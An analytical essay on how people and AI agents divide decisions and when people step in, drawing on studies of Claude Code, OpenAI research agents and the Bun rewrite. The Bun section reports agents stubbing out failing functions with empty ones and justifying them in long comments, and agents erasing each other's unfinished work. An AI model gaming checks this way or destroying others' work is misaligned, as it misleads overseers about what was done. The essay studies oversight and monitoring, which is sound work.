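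Picking the next step is also a smaller decision than picking the problem. gentic.news still lists choosing which problems matter, and seeing when an approach is a dead end, as a human advantage "for now". "Research taste" therefore covers too many different decisions to assign as a whole to either the person or the agent. By spring 2026 the model may well have been better than the researcher at judging what to try next in an experiment, but not at judging whether the experiment was worth doing.

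Authority is different, because a better agent doesn't weaken it. Even if the agent could judge more accurately than the finance director which customers deserve a refund, the company would still have to answer for the payments, and the agent can't do that on its behalf. But someone who must answer for a decision doesn't have to make it each time. The director can authorise all refunds under $50 in advance and decide the larger ones herself. Her authority also doesn't make her a good judge. If she signs a list of refunds that she can't assess, her signature doesn't make the list more likely to be correct. The signature may still be required. In that case the agent isn't allowed to act alone, and the choice is between a person with an agent and a person alone.

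Each of the three grounds can also apply to a different person. In the billing case, the engineer can judge the code, a sales manager knows what customers were promised, and the finance director can approve refunds. An agent that sends every question to whoever started the run will get some confident answers from the wrong person.

### Dividing by level and dividing by subtask

A person and an agent can split a task by level or by subtask. If they split it by level, the person sets the goal, the limits and the standard for a finished job, and the agent decides how to do the work. If they split it by subtask, each handles whole parts of the job, including the details. For example, an engineer might write a rounding function and speak to the finance department while the agent searches the code and writes the tests.

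Dividing by subtask works best when the pieces are clearly separate and everyone knows in advance who is better at each. It takes more of the person's time, because she has to do her own pieces, and someone has to fit the pieces together. Dividing by level takes less of her time, since one instruction can cover hours of work. Its weakness is that details can alter the goal. For example, the way code rounds a charge can determine whether thousands of customers pay a few cents too much. An agent that controls how the work is done will therefore decide part of the goal too, possibly without anyone noticing.

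People who use coding agents mostly make the planning decisions and leave the execution decisions to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed every meaningful decision in each session and credited it to the user or to Claude. It also classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

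The percentages make the line between the two look sharper than it is. For instance, the classifier counts the choice of programming language as execution. That is reasonable for a throwaway script, but in the largest case described below, the choice of language was the reason for the project. The classifier also gives equal weight to every decision it counts as meaningful, whether the choice is of a file name or an approach. And because it works from the transcript, it will tend to miss decisions that Claude made by writing the code one way and not another.

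Claude does more work after each instruction when it makes more of the decisions. A typical session has about four rounds of instruction and work, with around 10 actions by Claude in each. Claude took about eight actions per round when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

People who know more about a task also hand over more of it at a time. A novice's instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, and Anthropic found this gap within every kind of work. This is probably because an expert's instruction settles questions that the agent would otherwise have to bring back to the person. An accountant who lists the exact rules that a script must enforce, for example, has made the hard decisions before the run begins. Some of the link may come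 from how expertise was measured, though. The model rated expertise partly on how precisely people framed their directions, so a person who writes precise instructions will look like an expert, and precise instructions probably produce longer stretches of work whoever writes them.

### Who leads in ordinary chatbot use

Most people who work with AI don't use a coding agent. Shao and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 249,834 conversations from consumer traffic on the Claude.ai chatbot between 25 April and 9 May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data through Clio, a tool that uses a model to label each conversation and shows researchers only the totals. The study placed 72% of the conversations at H4 on the Human Agency Scale, where the person leads and the AI assists. It placed 18.2% at H1 or H2, where the AI works alone or with minimal input.

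The split depended heavily on the task. The AI did most of the work in 58.7% of conversations about making a presentation, 53.3% of those about converting a document to another format, and 42.9% of those about making a spreadsheet. In such tasks, the user mainly contributes the first request, and mistakes are easy to see and fix. None of the three grounds is a reason for her to do much more than state what she wants.

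People involved agents in serious work. Of the conversations that contained a task the researchers could assess, 56% involved something that affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could have a large financial or operational impact. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% of conversations fell into the most serious category, which includes contracts and regulatory filings.

People kept more control as the stakes rose, mainly by saying more carefully what they wanted. Between the least and the most serious tasks, the average conversation grew from 6.5 to 12.4 turns, requests became about 21% more specific, and the share of people who used the AI's output without changing it fell from 21% to 13%. The tendency to break the work into smaller parts peaked in the second most serious category and dipped slightly for the most serious tasks. So here too people mostly divided the work by level.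 With a contract, for example, they described what they needed in more detail and then reworked the AI's draft, and few wrote some clauses themselves and left the others to the AI.

These figures describe chatbots and would probably look different for agents. The sample leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A chatbot produces text that the user then has to do something with, so its design keeps the user directing the work. The labels were also tested on very few conversations. For each of the study's 17 measures, Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on 10 conversations from a public collection. The model agreed with them 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote its instructions until it agreed every time on the same sample. Even if it had agreed every time on 10 new conversations, its true accuracy could still have been about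 70%. Ordinary labelling errors could not reverse the gap between 72% and 18%, but the figures are too uncertain for their decimal places to mean much.

What people do with AI may differ from what they would like to do. The 2025 Stanford survey that introduced the Human Agency Scale asked workers which of their tasks they wanted an agent to take over, asked AI experts which of those tasks current agents could handle, and sorted the tasks into four zones:

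| | Experts think agents can do it | Experts think agents can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want to hand it over | Green light: automate | Opportunity for research and development |
| Workers want to keep it | Red light: automate with caution | Low priority |

The red-light zone is the awkward one for dividing up decisions, because workers may want to keep a task for different reasons. A worker may know something about the task that isn't written down, in which case the information ground applies and her reluctance is useful evidence. She may also enjoy the task or fear for her job. An employer should take these reasons seriously, but they don't make the result any better. The zones also don't show where a person and an agent together would outperform an agent working alone, since the survey measured workers' wishes and experts' opinions, not results. The experts were judging the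 agents of 2025, so some of the research opportunities have probably become green lights by now.

### How researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic share their work with agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announces that the company has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The first two kinds of decision rest on capability and information, and the last is mostly a matter of authority.

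To see what its researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's list of research tasks:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design the research ideas and the engineering specifications.
3. Build the code and the datasets.
4. Run the training, the evaluations and the hardware.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
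6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share.

That does not show that people keep the planning to themselves, because OpenAI measured the share in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The decision to drop a line of research can be written in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. Even if agents made half of the planning decisions at OpenAI, planning could still be a tiny part of what they write. Anthropic's count of decisions in Claude Code sessions is better evidence, although it covers the general public and not AI researchers.

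Agents now handle some questions that researchers used to bring to each other. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support have also declined. OpenAI offers this partly as anecdote, but it fits the idea that people are consulted for information an agent lacks. Researchers used to ask colleagues who knew how the company's systems behave, and they no longer have that reason to ask when an agent can read the code and the logs.

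The total amount of agent work has grown quickly. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. A researcher who spent all day watching her agents, one at a time, would have about 19 minutes for each hour they ran, so she couldn't make most of the execution decisions herself. However, running time measures only activity, and an agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in that time.

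### What an intervention proves

OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeed and how often people step in. It used an AI agent to classify whether each task that researchers gave their coding agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents "still require significant human steering to be successful", especially on complex tasks.

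The figure supports a weaker conclusion, because it doesn't show how many runs succeeded only because the researcher intervened. Suppose that 55 out of 100 successful runs included an intervention (the report gives only "over half"). In some of the 55, the researcher may have rescued a run heading for failure. In others, she may have changed her mind about what she wanted, answered a question the agent could have looked up, or helped with a run that would have succeeded anyway. The number that succeeded only because of her could be anywhere from 0 to 55. OpenAI does not define an intervention, so a message telling the agent to carry on may count as one.

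Looking only at successes makes this harder to interpret. People probably step in more often when a run is going badly, so failed runs may contain even more interventions than successful ones. Some of those interventions may have caused the failure. To find out what the interventions contributed, OpenAI would have to randomly select some runs to leave alone and compare their results with the others.

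The number could also understate how much people contribute. A researcher who spends an hour writing a careful instruction may not need to intervene, and her run would then count as a success without steering.

OpenAI left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, so its figures on success and intervention probably describe the checkable part of research better than the rest. Repairing a data pipeline has a clear outcome, because the pipeline either runs or doesn't, but finding out whether an idea deserves more work often has none. The researcher's judgement also matters most in that second kind of task. OpenAI doesn't report how accurate its classifier is on the tasks that remain.

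### Reading Anthropic's automation index

Eleven days after OpenAI published its figures, Anthropic published the automation index mentioned earlier, which rated 26% of the company's research work AL4 (the AI leads) and none of it AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the AL4 share was under 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 (the AI collaborates) or above in August. At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3.

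IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic arrived at the ratings. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records of July 2026, including Slack messages. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then investigated how Anthropic's staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate instance of Claude judged the level of automation.

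Claude thus rated Claude's own contribution. The separate judge can catch a careless reading of the evidence, but two instances of similar models are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between Claude and a person would be. The ratings could be too high because the model exaggerated what it did, or too low because its instructions told it to be strict.

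The records themselves are a more likely source of bias. An agent's work leaves a complete trace of commands, code and messages, but a researcher who decides over lunch to abandon an approach may leave no record, or only a line on Slack. The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on who makes such decisions, so the evidence is weakest on the decisions that matter most for the rating. If the missing decisions are mostly human ones, the index rates too much of the work as AL4.

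The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may also make a real change look larger than it was, because an index with a threshold counts a task fully as soon as it crosses the line. If much of Anthropic's work was just below AL4 in February, a moderate improvement in the model could have moved a quarter of it across.

The two companies' reports are consistent with each other. People intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI, which is compatible with AL4 because Epoch AI's description of that level includes a person who corrects the agent's course. A task can therefore count as "led" by Claude in one report and as steered by a researcher in the other. We can't tell from either set of figures whether people still make the remaining decisions because they make them better or only because nobody has handed them over yet.

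### One engineer and 64 agents

A large software project from May 2026 shows how a person and an agent can divide individual decisions. Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release the memory they use themselves. Mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

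*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had up to 64 agents working at once to convert all 535,496 lines in 11 days. He used Claude Code with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He and his team work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's product.

| Stage | What Sumner decided or checked | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
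| Choosing the project | Moved to Rust instead of C++ or stricter house rules for Zig; converted everything at once; kept the old design | Nothing |
| Setting the rules | Discussed for three hours how each Zig pattern should look in Rust; read the resulting guides | Wrote the guides; worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory |
| Translating | Tried three files first; separated the agents that write from the agents that review | Translated 1,448 files, with two reviewers for each change |
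| Compiling | Banned workarounds that needed long excuses | Fixed about 16,000 errors |
| Testing | Kept Bun's existing tests as the standard; confirmed that none were being skipped | Fixed failures until every test passed on six platforms |
| Finishing | Tried the program himself; merged the new code; delayed its release | Cleaned up the code |

Sumner made the high-level decisions about what to build and what would count as finished, and the agents wrote the code. He also decided how the agents should work together, and much of his steering consisted of this. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that had produced the faulty code and let the agents redo the code.

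Sumner had to do this within minutes of starting the full translation, when agents that shared a folder began running commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work. He had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid those commands, and then split the agents across four copies of the code. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and some agents replaced the functions that failed with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

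All three grounds appear in the case, though capability is harder to see. He chose to convert everything at once because he had once moved a similar program from one language to another by hand, and that experience was not in Bun's files. Only someone with authority over the project could merge a million lines of new code or hold back the release. As for capability, any good programmer would see that an empty function defeats the purpose of making a program compile, and the reviewing agents evidently could too once he had told them what to look for. Until then, they had lacked a clear statement of what he wanted.

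Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year for the same job. At the billing example's rate of $100 an hour, that is roughly $600,000 of work. The agents cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner's own time, 11 twelve-hour days, would add about $13,000, and security reviews and repairs after the merge would add more. He says his team would never have spent a year on the job and would realistically have kept fixing memory bugs one at a time. Nobody ran the agents without him for comparison, but the early collisions suggest that they would not have got far with their original instructions.

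The project was also unusually well suited to agents. Bun's tests contain more than a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. Sumner could use them to judge code he had no time to read in full. The engineer with the billing fault has no such standard, because nobody has written down what the correct charge is.

Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Sumner writes that Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June. Willison (2026), a software blogger, searched his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun 1.4.0 in it, when the latest public release was 1.3.14. This supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping an unreleased version, though it isn't evidence of the code's quality.

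By July the team had fixed all 19 known faults that the conversion had introduced. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. One came from the size of each block in Bun's list of file names, the kind of choice Sumner had left to the agents. The agent translating that part put in a small temporary number, with a note that a later stage would supply the real one, but that never happened. The limit on file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some users' projects were large enough to reach it.

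## When the person should step in, and who starts the stop

The agent that put a temporary number into Bun's list of file names could have stopped to ask Sumner for the right one. His answer would have taken little time and might have prevented the fault. But if each of his dozens of agents had stopped to ask whenever it was unsure, he would have spent nearly all his time answering them.

A stop is worth making when the expected gain from the person's input exceeds the cost of the delay and of her attention:

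(chance that her input improves the work) × (what the improvement saves) > (cost of her time) + (cost of the delay)

Suppose the billing agent doesn't know whether the new daily rate should also apply to customers who pay yearly. Its guess is 80% likely to be right. If the guess is wrong, the engineer will find the mistake at review, and the repair will cost $60. Answering a question and getting back to her work takes her three minutes, which costs $5 at $100 an hour. Keeping the run waiting 20 minutes for her reply costs another $2. (These numbers are invented too.) Asking saves 20% of $60, or $12, on average and costs $7, so the agent should ask. If the guess were 95% likely to be right, asking would save only $3, and the agent should carry on and note its assumption. At these costs, the agent should ask when its guess has more than about a 12% chance of being wrong.

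Doubt alone doesn't justify stopping to ask the engineer. If the agent can't decide between two names for a function and either would do, asking has no benefit. If the engineer sometimes gives wrong answers, any estimate of the benefit of asking should subtract the expected harm from them.

In *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter rule for a system in which several agents write software tools. The system calls a person only if the expected benefit outweighs the demand on her time and the agent's chance of success is below a minimum that depends on the risk. The second condition saves her attention for risky work, but it also rules out quick, useful questions from an agent that is reliable enough. The rule also limits her total time, which matters when she looks after several agents, because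 answering one may mean neglecting another. Daull and colleagues set the trigger by hand or with simple heuristics, so their trial with ten data scientists doesn't show whether the full rule picks good moments to call a person.

The same rule covers clarification requests and interruptions, but the agent and the person each have only part of the information it requires. The agent may have some indication of which steps were guesses, but it can't ask about a mistake it hasn't detected. The engineer can spot a mistake that the agent made with full confidence, but only if she is looking. Interruptions are therefore more expensive than they seem, because watching a 30-minute run from start to finish costs $50 of her time even if she never steps in. A question takes none of her time until it arrives.

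### Too often and too late

An agent that stops too often wastes the person's attention. If the billing agent asked 20 questions like the one above, each about a guess that was 95% likely to be right, the questions would cost $140 and save $60. People who receive many requests may also start to approve them without reading them.

An agent that stops too late, or never, wastes work. Suppose it makes the wrong guess about yearly customers at step 5 of a 40-step run, and each later step depends on that guess and costs $2 to redo. Correcting the guess one step later costs $2, but correcting it 30 steps later costs $60, and by then the agent may have written tests that pass only under the wrong rule. The engineer also has more to read before she finds the cause. She can't undo some steps, such as an email to customers.

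A good time for the agent to ask a question is often just before other work begins to depend on the answer. If it asks earlier, the question may be unnecessary because the answer is in the next file it opens, or the engineer may not have a view until she sees a draft invoice.

### Who stops whom in Claude Code

The largest study of these stops is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). For the study, Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions and see when people approved, interrupted or answered, but it could see only single tool calls on its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude classified the material, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations.

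In Claude Code, a turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025. Because the person usually gets control back within a minute, the timing of a stop matters mainly in the rare long turns.

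By default, Claude Code users approve each action, but they can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks became more complex. Across 500,000 sessions, it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can judge its own uncertainty to some extent, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Complex tasks also give Claude more occasions to ask, so the rate could rise even if Claude were no better at choosing when to do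 so.

Claude also sorted the reasons for stops, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
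| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 23% of Claude's stops were about access or approval. A more capable model would still have to make many of these stops, because it would still lack the password or the permission. Some choices between approaches depend on what the person wants, but a better model could settle others by itself.

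Only interruptions for the first and last reasons, 37% of the total, were clearly steering. Another 14% came from people who had enough help or wanted to take over.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The model, the product and the staff's habits all changed in those months, and the study can't separate their effects. The fall is consistent with the higher interruption rate among experienced users, because that rate counts interruptions per turn across all users, while the staff figure counts interventions per session at one company. OpenAI's figures from 2026 show that people still intervened in long runs.

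### More attention, or different users and different work

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic considers a form of active monitoring. This interpretation is plausible and fits the most common reason for interrupting, but there are at least four other possible explanations for the same figures.

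*The people at each session count differ.* The curves cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025. When the study came out, the oldest of these were five months old, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start, and people who disliked working this way may have left before reaching 750. To separate learning from selection, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

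*The work differs.* People interrupt more on complex tasks, and experienced users may bring more of those. The work also changed while these users were gaining experience. In its later study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. If experienced users were attempting harder tasks, they may have interrupted more simply because there were more errors to correct.

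*The turns are longer.* Experts in a task get about 12 actions from each instruction, and novices get about five. As people gain experience with the product, the share of turns they interrupt rises from 5% to 9%, but if their turns lengthen by the same ratio, interruptions fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

With step-by-step approval, a person can stop Claude by refusing an action. Under full auto-approval, interrupting is the only way to stop it during a turn. Some of the rise in interruptions could therefore be objections that people would otherwise have made by refusing an action.

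The study also reports the two rates separately, so it doesn't show that the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. One group could be watching closely while another has stopped looking. An interruption rate can't measure attention either, because in the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have followed every step and been satisfied, or may not have been watching.

Some evidence suggests that people who know the work are better at rescuing a session. Among sessions that hit trouble, such as a failed test, the later study found that 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. The comparison accounted for differences in the kind of work and its value. But Claude rated people as experts partly because they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them, so a successful rescue could have raised the rating.

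Software can also stop an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes an option in which a classifier checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as deleting files in bulk, before it runs. It is meant for people who want to leave a long task running without switching off every check. The classifier can catch a dangerous command while nobody is watching, but it would probably miss a harmless command that serves the wrong goal, which only someone who knows the goal can stop.

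### Who is involved in agents built by other companies

Data from the public API covers a wider range of agents, but in less detail. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

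These figures are less reassuring than they look. "In the loop in some way" could mean very little involvement. Claude inferred each answer from a single call and its context, so it could have missed a person who reviewed the work later, and some of the calls were probably tests with no real effects. The sample also counts calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times, and software engineering made up nearly half of all calls. Even a rate of 0.8% comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Under the rule for a stop, those are the actions for which a late correction doesn't help, so they may justify a pause even when the agent is very likely to be right. They also raise a separate question of consent.

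On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who allow the agent more independence. Neither explanation shows that complex tasks need people less. If people have to skip most steps of a complex task, the timing of the remaining stops matters more.

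### Teaching an agent when to stop

One way to choose those moments is to learn from when people step in. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent that browses the web. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choosing. Participants could pause the agent at any step, act in its place and hand control back. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 short runs, averaging seven to nine steps.

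People stepped in for three main reasons: to correct mistakes or break the agent out of a loop, to help with parts of web pages it couldn't handle, such as awkward menus and tests that block automated visitors, and to enforce their preferences. They had never stated some of these preferences. For example, people thought to mention a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing another. Even a perfect agent would have needed help with unstated preferences, because they weren't in the instruction.

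Guo and colleagues described each person by how often she stepped in, how many steps she took, how late in the run she acted, and whether she gave control back. A clustering program then sorted the 20 people into four styles:

| Style | How often the person steps in | When | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No regular point | Lets the agent finish |
| Hands-on | Often, for many steps | Fairly late | Often alternates with the agent |
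| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Regularly gives control back |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually finishes the task herself |

The styles are useful as descriptions, but a sample of 20 people is too small to establish that there are exactly four, and the researchers had told the program to find four groups. The same person might also be hands-off when checking the weather and hands-on when booking a flight.

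The researchers then trained models to predict, before each action, whether the person would step in. The model saw the run so far, the current web page and the action that the agent was about to take. The test set had 251 steps, and people had stepped in at 37 of them. The counts below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper:

| Predictor | Stops predicted | Right | False alarms | Missed |
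|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at every step | 251 | 37 | 214 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 222 | 34 | 188 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 59 | 21 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 36 | 29 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 16 | 8 | 8 | 29 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |

Training nearly eliminated false alarms, but the trained model still missed 29 of the 37 moments when people stepped in. It was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as a program that never stops. Guo and colleagues also use a timing score, which rewards predicting a stop at the exact step where the person stepped in and penalizes false alarms more the earlier they come before that step. The trained model scored 0.303 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.293, which is no real difference with so few interventions. The headline improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% is in percentage points and compares the trained models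 with the same models before training, when they did far worse than a program that never stops.

Which predictor is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which a single accuracy score doesn't show. Compared with the trained model, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught eight more moments and raised 51 more false alarms. It would be the better choice if a missed moment were more than about six times as bad as a needless question. That could easily be true when the agent is making a purchase, but is unlikely when it is looking up the weather.

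Guo and colleagues put a trained model into a live web agent, which asked for help only when the model predicted that the person would want to step in. Sixteen people used it and answered six questions, including whether they felt in control and whether stepping in was worth the effort. Their ratings were on average 36.8% higher than those for the earlier version. Both versions used the same underlying agent, so people seem to have liked the change in how it involved them.

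The result is weaker evidence for the model's timing. Only four of the 16 people had used the earlier agent, so the other 12 had nothing to compare the new one with. New and returning participants seem to have differed by a statistically significant amount on two of the six questions, yet the researchers pooled them. The new agent also interrupted people less, and they may have liked that rather than its timing. Testing a version that asked equally rarely but at random moments would have shown how much the timing added. The ratings are also little evidence of whether people got better results.

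Even a perfect predictor of when people step in would not learn when they should. Hands-on users in CowCorpus tended to act late in a run, when corrections take a lot of work, and a model that copied them would ask late too. To learn when to stop, it would need data on what each intervention saved, which the recordings don't include.

### Models that help before they are needed

Models may have the opposite fault when they watch someone else work. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied tutoring by having a small model play a student and reason through a problem in writing. A second model, the teacher, saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or step in with a message, but it could step in only once. The experiment used four teacher models and 1,500 problems, which covered mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers.

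The teachers stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after seeing 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually stepped in before seeing 100 characters, about one line of text. They also stepped in on 98% and 100%, respectively, of the problems that the student would have solved without help. Instructions to step in only when necessary made little difference.

Teo and colleagues also gave 30 of the brain teasers to human teachers, with 25 people seeing the reasoning piece by piece. People stepped in on 74% of trials and the models on 94%. The difference in timing was larger. People waited until they had seen 74% of the reasoning, while the models stepped in after 24%. The models also revealed the full solution more often, in 14.2% of their messages compared with 5.4% for people.

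Whether the models helped too often depends on the goal. The student would have failed 24 of the 30 brain teasers, so a teacher who cared only about correct answers had good reason to step in on 80% of them. By that standard, people stepped in slightly too rarely. The teacher faced no penalty for sending a message, so the models had no reason to save the student's attention. If the goal is for the student to learn, giving away the answer defeats the purpose, but the experiment provides only weak evidence about learning. The simulated students did no better on new problems after receiving help, and a model playing a student may not learn as a person does.

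The stronger evidence against stepping in early comes from a second version of the experiment, in which the teacher models saw all of the student's reasoning, and whether the answer was right, before deciding whether and where to step in. They stepped in on only 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student would have solved. Help turned a right answer into a wrong one in 1.2% of these cases, compared with 5.4% when the teacher had to decide along the way. The net gain in accuracy rose from 20 to 30 percentage points. The models could evidently tell where help was needed once they had the evidence, but they didn't wait for it when it came gradually. No real supervisor knows in advance whether a run will succeed, so an agent could get only part of that improvement by waiting.

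These models were interrupting someone else's work, so the tendency may not carry over to an agent that interrupts its own work to ask a person for help. In the CowCorpus test, Gemma before training would have stopped at 222 of 251 steps, but the three commercial models predicted 44 to 75 stops, much closer to the 37 that people made. The commercial models' main problem was choosing the wrong steps. If an agent asks too often, a developer can make it ask less, but that won't improve the questions it still asks.

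### Where to put a few reviews

A person can also schedule reviews before the run starts. She then doesn't have to watch the run or rely on the agent to notice its own mistakes. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) examines where to place a fixed number of reviews.

In their model, an agent produces a piece of work in T stages, such as the sections of a report, and a person reviews it after K of them. She knows what she wants, but the agent knows only what she has told it. Three assumptions determine the result:

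- The longer the agent works without a review, the further it drifts from what she wants. In the simplest version, the expected error of a stage is r, the number of stages since the last review.
- After a review, the agent revises the new stages, and a fraction κ of their error remains.
- Each review costs more than the one before, because she reads the whole draft again. Reading s stages costs ηs, where η is the cost of reading one stage.

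The best review schedule minimises the error left in the finished work plus the effort of reading. Luo and Ding prove that under this schedule, the gaps between reviews never get shorter as the work goes on, which they call the nonuniformity principle. The reviews come close together at first and then further apart.

In an example with ten stages and three reviews, κ = 0.2 (a review removes 80% of the error) and η = 0.4 (the amount added to the total for each stage the person reads). The person reviews after stages 1, 4 and 9. Stage 1 has an error of 1, stages 2 to 4 have errors of 1, 2 and 3, and stages 5 to 9 have errors of 1 to 5. These add up to 22, and the reviews reduce them to 4.4. Stage 10 gets no review and keeps its error of 1, so the remaining error is 5.4. The person reads 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 stages, which adds 5.6. The total is 11.0, the lowest possible in this case.

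The table compares this schedule with others. The last two columns give each schedule's quality score, out of ten, in two experiments by Luo and Ding.

| Reviews after stages | Error left | Reading cost | Total | Score: literature review | Score: web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 0 | 55.0 | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 28.6 | 2.4 | 31.0 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
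| 1, 4, 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 7.0 | 9.6 | 16.6 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

In the worked case, spacing the reviews nearly evenly (stages 2, 5 and 8) is only 9% worse than the best schedule. Using all three reviews at the start is much worse, because the agent drifts for seven stages with no correction. That schedule is best only when reading takes a great deal of effort. If reviews are weak and reading takes a fair amount of effort (κ = 0.7 and η = 1.3), the best schedule is stages 1, 3 and 6.

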